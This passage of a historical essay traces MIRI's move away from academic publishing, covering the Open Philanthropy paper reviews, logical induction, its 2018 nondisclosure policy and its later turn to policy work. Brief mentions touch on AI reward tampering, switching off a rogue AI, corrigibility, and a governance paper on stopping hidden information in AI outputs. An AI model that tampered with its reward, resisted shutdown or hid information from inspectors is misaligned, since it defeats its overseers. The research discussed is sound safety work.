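The HOL paper was the exception. HOL is a formal logic that several proof-checking programs use, and the paper showed how such a system can reason about proofs in a system much like itself. The outside reviewer, in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), called the results "an important milestone" and estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. The reviewer noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried the method on a self-updating program. Both advisers who read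 the paper doubted that practical AI systems would run into the problem it addressed, although one thought the paper was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of.

"Inductive Coherence" describes a procedure that keeps revising its probabilities for mathematical statements and respects certain logical relations between them in the long run. One outside reviewer asked why anyone should care about those particular relations. The procedure was also extremely slow, and anyone who had to stop it early probably couldn't tell how close its estimate was to the final one. The same reviewer had glanced at two or three other MIRI papers and found "no real computer science sensibilities" in the researchers, but was enthusiastic about the general area.

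"Asymptotic Convergence" did worst. It is about a forecaster who must predict the results of computations that take longer and longer to finish, and who can consult a collection of other forecasters. One reviewer found gaps in the central proof and thought it close to self-defeating to assume unlimited computing power in a paper about reasoning without enough of it. This reviewer thought a specialist would need a couple of weeks to reproduce the results and perhaps a month or two to write a correct proof, but another wrote that any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive the main results "in a day or two".

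Open Philanthropy was just as doubtful that the work was relevant. Its advisers generally did not think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial to making AI safe. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Christiano tended to be more optimistic about MIRI than the other advisers.

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to pay for four to six more researchers, but gave $500,000 instead. It said it made the grant because it was unsure of its own judgement, wanted more people and more kinds of thinking in the field, and believed MIRI deserved some support for having described the alignment problem early and in detail. Part of the money was compensation for the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review. The stated reasons were mostly unrelated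 to the quality of the papers.

Open Philanthropy's reservations included MIRI's limited contact with mainstream academia and its lack of practical experience in machine learning, except for Taylor. Academic contact was one of MIRI's main reasons for presenting papers at conferences, and after two years it had made little progress.

### MIRI's predictions and replies

Before the reviews began, Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation for Open Philanthropy, asked Soares to predict them. Soares gave these probabilities for the outside reviewers' opinions:

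| Paper | Bad | Middling | Good | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL | 25% | 65% | 10% | Very favourable, from one reviewer |
| Inductive Coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Unenthusiastic |
| Asymptotic Convergence | 35% | 57% | 8% | Mostly negative |
| Optimal Predictors | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |

When MIRI announced the grant, it acknowledged that the reviews were "generally negative" and said they mostly matched these low-confidence predictions. That is fair for the two papers on logical uncertainty, but the HOL paper did much better than Soares had expected. As he remembered it, Fallenstein and Kumar had removed the AI motivation entirely, and he feared reviewers would not see the point. The outside reviewer was content to judge the paper mainly as a contribution to theorem proving. This fits Soares's earlier explanation for the journal rejections,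 though one favourable review can't prove it.

Soares had also said that serious technical flaws would surprise him. He conceded that the proof in "Asymptotic Convergence" was "a bit lax", and Taylor posted clarifications. But when the reviewer who found the gaps suggested a simpler standard method, Soares answered that the paper already contained an example where that method fails. As for slowness, he said that the existing ideal theories of reasoning cannot be computed at all, so a procedure a computer could run in principle was progress.

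His main defence was that the two papers mattered only as a pair. "Inductive Coherence" makes probabilities respect logical relations, so two statements that exclude each other can't both be likely. "Asymptotic Convergence" makes them respect observed patterns, such as the frequencies of the digits of π. The obvious method for achieving either aim hindered the other, and trying to reconcile them had led to logical induction. The outside reviewers could not have known this, because they did not see the new result.

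MIRI had also warned that even if it had made real progress, reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. Open Philanthropy recorded the warning but saw no compelling alternative to the reviews. If the warning was right, the reviews were weak evidence against MIRI's research, and papers of this kind would also have been a poor way to win over conference audiences and referees, who have even less time for discussion.

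A critic pressed Soares on this in an online exchange that autumn, arguing that MIRI could hardly have hoped for a more sympathetic hearing, since Dewey and Christiano had both worked with it before. The critic asked why MIRI had not sent the papers that academics would rate most highly. Soares replied that MIRI had submitted "A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem", the UAI paper, but Open Philanthropy had left it out because it did not meet the other criteria. He had put that paper's chance of a good outside review at over 40%, higher than for any paper in the table. He said that if he had been choosing for technical impressiveness, he would have sent that paper and one by Andrew Critch on Löb's theorem.

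So the sample probably understated what MIRI could do by academic standards. Soares accepted some of the blame for the rest. In the October answers, MIRI said one possible mistake of the past year was that he had overestimated how many concepts he shared with Open Philanthropy, which had wasted a lot of time.

A researcher who donated to MIRI found the comparison with a graduate student unfair. The donor argued that in a new field, much of the achievement lies in stating a problem precisely, after which the solution may be easy. The donor thought MIRI's output might match that of some of Oxford's most talented doctoral students in mathematics, a much higher standard than Open Philanthropy's wording suggested. One reviewer replied that they had considered whether MIRI's definitions were useful, not just how difficult its theorems were. The donor largely accepted this point. The published reviews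 also support it, for example in the question about the logical relations in "Inductive Coherence".

### The larger grant

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. It had expected to wait two years before a deeper reassessment. It acted sooner mainly because a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety had reviewed logical induction very positively. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of comparable standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement.

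Open Philanthropy still described itself as sceptical on balance, and had become more confident only that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable. MIRI had put the full logical induction paper online in September 2016 and was still submitting it for publication that October, so it was not among the 15 conference and workshop papers. Yet this research did the most to improve MIRI's standing with Open Philanthropy, its largest institutional critic, which gave more weight to one expert's opinion of it than to any conference's acceptance.

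### Where the new researchers came from

MIRI hired four full-time research fellows in 2015. Patrick LaVictoire came first, in March. Jessica Taylor joined in August and Andrew Critch a month later, and Scott Garrabrant started in December. The research team grew only from three people to six because Soares had moved from research to management.

MIRI directly explained only how Garrabrant came to join. According to Malo Bourgon, the summer workshops and a three-week fellows programme in 2015 led to job offers for Garrabrant and for Mihály Bárász, who planned to join later. Garrabrant had also been one of MIRI's paid research associates, who worked on its problems from other institutions.

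LaVictoire had co-authored MIRI's paper on cooperating programs at the AAAI-14 workshop. Critch had helped to found the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation that MIRI had supported at the start and that ran the summer fellows programme. Neither needed a conference talk to discover MIRI. Bourgon does not explain how Taylor came to the institute, but Soares was already expecting her in June 2015. Her own AAAI paper came after she was hired, so her recruitment led to the paper rather than resulting from it.

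Soares's hiring plans that June relied on the same channels. He said MIRI was short of talent rather than money. He expected to fix this with four or five more workshops, the fellows programme and one or two candidates who were already well advanced. He did not mention meeting candidates at conferences. By October 2016 MIRI had signed two more researchers, Bárász and Abram Demski. Demski too had been a research associate.

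Yudkowsky expected ideas like those in "Corrigibility" to attract students. In comments that Soares published with his replies to the reviews, he wrote that simple ideas about off switches were where he expected "the battle for the hearts of future grad students". He reasoned that someone who had seen one attempted solution fail would know not to repeat the mistake, and could understand why without difficult mathematics. This is a plausible reason to present such papers to a general AI audience, but the effect would show up mainly in what students at other institutions chose to study, and only later, if at all, in MIRI's hiring.

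## Why did MIRI move away from academic publishing?

In October 2016 MIRI still planned to publish in academic venues. It was submitting "Logical Induction" at the time. In a public question session that month, MIRI's Rob Bensinger mentioned its two UAI papers from that year and said the institute planned to publish in "similarly high-visibility venues".

In the same session, Soares said MIRI had probably spent too much of the year writing up results and research proposals. "Logical Induction" had been important to get right, but he thought MIRI could have written less, and faster. He still did much of the writing himself because he was quick at it, and he called technical writing talent one of MIRI's main bottlenecks. An employee had said much the same in 2014.

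When asked why MIRI's work so often failed to fit into journals, Soares gave two reasons. MIRI deliberately chose research that it expected academia and industry to leave alone, and it approached problems from a different angle than the researchers closest to those problems. In decision theory, for example, philosophers usually ask which choice seems reasonable to the person making it, while MIRI asked how to program a deterministic robot to reliably solve a decision problem. An answer to MIRI's question doesn't fit easily into the philosophers' long debate over whether to judge an action by what it causes or by what it is evidence for.

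### What happened to "Logical Induction"

Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors borrowed an idea from markets to deal with logical uncertainty. They treat each mathematical statement as a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and read the share's price as the reasoner's probability that the statement is true. Roughly, the reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no trader with an efficient strategy and a limit on possible losses can make unlimited profits by trading at its prices.

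Suppose a reasoner kept pricing shares in "this digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents as it moved to later digits. About one share in ten pays out $1, so a trader could keep selling them at 30 cents and gain an average of about 20 cents on each. A logical inductor can't be exploited this way forever, so its price has to settle near 10 cents. Garrabrant and his co-authors also gave an algorithm that meets this standard. As MIRI explained when it released the paper, a logical inductor also learns to predict that certain programs will halt, and it does so about as fast as someone can write the programs down.

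MIRI lists the full paper only as a preprint, alongside an abridged technical report. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) presented a peer-reviewed, 15-page version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, at Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge, a specialist conference. The result that most impressed MIRI's largest funder therefore reached an academic meeting, but not one of the big AI conferences.

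Other work from 2016 took years to reach journals. Andrew Critch's paper on Löb's theorem came out in *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019, and Vanessa Kosoy's paper on approximation algorithms followed in the *Journal of Applied Logics* in 2020.

### Less outreach and the first private research

Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016). The first four were also the Open Philanthropy advisers who reviewed MIRI's papers that year. Some of the problems in the paper also interested MIRI, such as how to stop a system from tampering with its own reward signal. But AI researchers were more likely to listen to authors from leading laboratories than to MIRI.

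In October 2016, Bensinger similarly said that OpenAI was better placed than MIRI to persuade people that long-run AI risk was serious, which made MIRI more confident in its plan to scale back outreach, especially to sceptics. The plan had not yet had much effect. He estimated that MIRI spent about six hours on research for each hour of outreach, and thought total outreach was probably still rising.

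In a footnote to its *2017 Updates and Strategy* (April 2017), MIRI said that "Concrete Problems" had led it to spend less time on the AI community at large and more on building collaborations with researchers it knew at OpenAI, Google Brain, DeepMind and elsewhere.

The update's main news was that senior staff now expected general AI sooner. They still thought there was a medium-to-high probability that nobody would build it by 2035, but on average the research staff considered an earlier date moderately more likely than they had a year or two before. They cited the money and talent entering the field, and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which had overtaken the best human players without, in MIRI's view, a large conceptual advance. If general AI was close, few important new groups would have time to appear, so MIRI's relationships with the existing ones mattered more.

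MIRI also announced that it would keep some exploratory research private until at least late 2017, because it couldn't tell whether the results would help other people build more powerful AI. It wanted to avoid bringing general AI closer, and to spare its researchers from weighing the dangers of publication each time they found something. Soares expected fewer new public results in 2017. On a scale from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable progress), he had given logical uncertainty and a related problem a 5 for both 2015 and 2016, and he predicted a 2 for 2017.

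In spring 2017, MIRI mentioned the time that writing takes as another factor, but added that the benefits would often outweigh this. Only six months earlier, Soares had regretted spending so much time on writing.

In December, MIRI (2017) said it hoped to hire about ten research staff over the next two years, mostly software engineers. It aimed to share new insights with leading and up-and-coming AI developers, a much smaller audience than the one it had sought at conferences. It also believed that any project fit to build general AI safely would have to keep its own research closed.

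### The 2018 policy

In November 2018 MIRI extended the restriction to most of its research, under a policy it called "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep most results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety. The announcement appeared under Soares's name, but several colleagues helped write it.

Much of the argument depends on what Soares called "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He gave the example of infinity, which confused him at ten, as it had confused the best mathematicians of 1700. By twenty he could think about it clearly, because he had learned the better concepts that later mathematicians worked out. Soares thought people were still similarly confused about ideas such as "optimization", and that MIRI's job was to clear up the confusion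 before anyone built general AI.

MIRI gave five reasons for the policy:

1. It was in a hurry to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that could wipe out humanity.
2. Half-formed ideas are of little use to other people. The physicist Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries about electricity and magnetism in hundreds of pages of notes, but most scientists could wait for James Clerk Maxwell to condense them into a few equations.
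3. Researchers would reach the important insights sooner if they did not have to write explanations or justify their intuitions to a wide audience.
4. Insights about alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and researchers could think more freely if they didn't have to worry about this.
5. Even if such a worry turned out to be silly, researchers could now tell their colleagues about an idea first and consider the danger only before releasing it more widely.

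Soares used two comparisons to explain the danger. Interval arithmetic, which calculates with guaranteed upper and lower limits on the error, makes calculations more reliable but no faster. He thought MIRI should spread discoveries like that as widely as possible. Probability theory, on the other hand, was central to developing the machine learning that recognises cats in photographs, though the theory alone doesn't let anyone do so. Soares thought it very hard to tell in advance which sort of discovery MIRI would make. As evidence that secrecy helped, he reported that researchers at closed retreats, himself included, had found they could think more freely, though how the work felt is weak evidence about its results.

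MIRI had recently come to think that general AI was closer, which is in some tension with this argument. Soares wrote that the danger mattered less if general AI was close, since a new theory would have little time to influence how people built it. But he added that the staff disagreed about the date, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if general AI came soon.

Soares wrote in a footnote that what bothered him most about academic papers was that he knew of no venue in AI where researchers could report being a little less confused about something than they used to be. A clarifying idea usually sounds obvious once someone has stated it, so it is hard to present as an impressive result. He also apologised that the papers he had written for academic publication did a poor job of explaining what had confused him in the first place.

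MIRI expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. It would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, and would get less useful criticism from outsiders. It would also do less to speed up other people's research. Donors would find it harder to judge whether the work deserved support, and keeping secrets would be socially awkward and a nuisance to organise. MIRI promised to work hard on the recruiting problem and was not very worried about the effect on other people's research, but it expected to bear the remaining drawbacks in full.

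According to Soares, MIRI hadn't adopted the policy years earlier because of these drawbacks. By 2018 they seemed bearable, since outreach was less of a special strength for MIRI than it had been before the Puerto Rico conference, and money was less scarce. The new research was also easier to staff because good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to it, whereas the older work had needed an unusual kind of mathematician.

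### Critics and referees

LessWrong readers discussed the policy under Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018). Ben Pace called it a very bad strategy for building a research field, but a sensible one for a group that cared only about making research progress. A reader who planned to write a dissertation on corrigibility and related problems worried about unknowingly repeating what MIRI had already found. Another said that the people who would join MIRI in five years were probably preparing by reading its work, and suggested that MIRI post rough notes once it was sure they were safe.

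A fourth reader thought MIRI was confusing itself by using "optimization" in two senses. Machine learning researchers mean finding the highest or lowest value of a mathematical function, but MIRI sometimes meant an agent changing the world to suit its preferences. Whether or not the reader was right, this was outside criticism of a concept MIRI wanted to clarify, and MIRI could expect less such criticism if it published less.

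The clearest example of how academic referees received MIRI's later work comes from philosophy. In "Functional Decision Theory", Yudkowsky and Soares argued that an agent should ask which output of its decision procedure would have the best results, rather than only which action would, because other systems may be running or predicting the same procedure. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz wrote in *On Functional Decision Theory* that he had refereed the paper for a journal and recommended major revisions. According to Schwarz, the editors rejected it because Yudkowsky and Soares had already revised it once and serious problems remained. He wanted to explain why the theory had trouble gaining support among academic philosophers and why he thought it was wrong.

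Academic decision theorists had said little in public about functional decision theory, according to *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, which was written partly to fill that gap. But *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presented the theory in *The Journal of Philosophy*, one of the discipline's most respected journals. The paper began with the two leading theories of rational choice, offered new counterexamples to them, and then proposed functional decision theory as a solution. This suggests that part of the trouble was how MIRI presented its ideas, and that it could reach an academic audience when it worked with a philosopher and started from a problem philosophers were already working on.

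Some people made a more general case for peer review. Before 2013, someone at the institute argued that academic papers forced its researchers to write more clearly and connect their ideas to existing work, and that review often improved the papers. In a later online discussion of alignment research, a commenter warned that researchers can easily mistake half-thought-through ideas, or work somebody has already done, for progress, and that referees would quickly spot these problems.

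MIRI said it doubted the referees more than the value of criticism. One of its researchers argued online that physicists have had a long time to learn which arguments in their subject go wrong, but alignment has no such community. The researcher suggested that people with different intuitions might therefore do better to work separately until some of them had results that could persuade the rest. In the 2018 announcement, Soares added that he kept finding deep misunderstandings among people who had read MIRI's papers, and concluded that these readers were not getting much out of the papers. Both points are reasonable, but they make it hard for outsiders to show that MIRI has made a mistake.

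### Which explanations fit the dates?

MIRI itself gave most of the explanations for its retreat. Other groups were doing more outreach, which explains well why MIRI spent less time on AI researchers in general. The timing also fits, since MIRI cut back after "Concrete Problems" appeared. But the growth in outreach doesn't explain why MIRI also stopped releasing most of its results.

MIRI moved away from academic publishing because it feared speeding up AI. It gave this fear as a reason for private research in April 2017 and again in 2018, but the worry was older. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, recalled the institute trying "paranoidly" to make sure that "Logical Induction" was not dangerous before releasing it.

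The poor fit between MIRI's work and academic venues explains the timing less well, because the work suited journals and conferences no better in 2014, when MIRI was beginning to submit more of it. Soares still blamed the poor fit in both 2016 and 2018, and outsiders also thought that work so far from the mainstream would be hard to publish. The poor fit probably made publishing less rewarding, and so easier to give up.

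MIRI was less consistent about whether writing was worth the effort. Soares complained about the effort in 2016. In early 2017 MIRI thought the benefits usually outweighed it, but by late 2018 MIRI again cited time spent on explanation as a reason to publish less. By then a good deal of its work was on research it didn't intend to publish anyway.

In its statements, MIRI never gives Open Philanthropy's lukewarm reviews as a reason, so any link is an inference. Soares replied to the reviews in September 2016, a month before Bensinger talked of publishing in prominent venues, so they evidently didn't put MIRI off academic publishing immediately. They may still have added to Soares's sense that readers misunderstood the papers. The larger grant of 2017 had a more obvious effect, because it eased the shortage of money that had made secrecy too expensive.

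### The end of the private research

In December 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress" on the new research but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". The project was an attempt to find a practical way to build alignable AI without gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that developers use to train neural networks. He and Yudkowsky were no longer hopeful enough about it to make it their main work. Soares didn't know whether MIRI had carried out the project badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong.

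He also said the work had been moving too slowly. MIRI had adopted its policy largely to speed up the work, so the policy's results were disappointing too, though the work may have gone even more slowly in public. Outsiders can't judge this because MIRI released few technical details.

MIRI's fundraising suffered less than it had feared. In 2020, Open Philanthropy gave it $4.38 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave more than $900,000. MIRI spent over $7.4 million that year, roughly four times as much as in 2017. MIRI (2025) recalled that its team was at its largest in 2020.

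Some research remained public throughout. In 2020 MIRI highlighted Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames", a way of describing agents that have no fixed boundary with their surroundings, and Kosoy's work with Alex Appel on reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the truth. But MIRI warned that its public work was unrepresentative of its research overall. Its publications page lists two papers by Garrabrant for 2021 and then nothing until 2024. In 2021 and 2022 MIRI mostly looked for a better plan, debated with other people working on AI risk and wrote up its general views.

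### From research to policy

Malo Bourgon, by then MIRI's chief executive, announced in 2024 that policy and communication would probably take priority over research, a change MIRI had begun in 2023. MIRI now thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and it wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI more intelligent than people. ChatGPT's release had also made politicians and the public more willing to discuss the risk of extinction than MIRI had expected.

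A colleague, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed in a footnote because she thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. She also expected more from building consensus among researchers and influencing decision-makers at AI companies than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. Her position was closer to MIRI's aims in 2015 than to its new strategy.

The Agent Foundations team, which had continued the research behind many of the conference papers, left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results from this kind of work in time. It had considered giving the team a different focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's financial sponsorship, but decided to part ways. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), written a little over a month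 after he lost his job, team member Abram Demski said that MIRI had "eliminated" the team.

MIRI now writes mainly for the public and policymakers. In 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller arguing that nobody should build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods. MIRI introduced AI StopWatch, which carries news and commentary seven days a week, in *Announcing* (2026). As of early December 2026, the latest items on MIRI's site included memos on whether people could switch off a rogue AI and on China's willingness to negotiate. MIRI still supports a small amount of alignment research.

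MIRI's governance researchers have gone back to academic workshops. In July 2026 they had six papers at a workshop on technical AI governance at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. The papers, described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), are mostly about how countries that distrust each other could enforce limits on AI. Robi Rahman calculated that a developer could exceed the highest existing regulatory threshold, 10^26 computing operations, with less than $4 billion of hardware split into groups too small for regulators to track. Naci Cankaya won a best paper award for showing how an inspector could reproduce an AI system's outputs exactly, which removes small numerical differences that a cheater could use to hide information.

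MIRI's Technical Governance Team is also trying to bring other people into its field. It announced a research fellowship in December 2025, and in September 2026 it published reading lists and advice for newcomers on its blog, the *MIRI TGT Blog*. In 2018 MIRI had said that field-building was no longer one of its aims.
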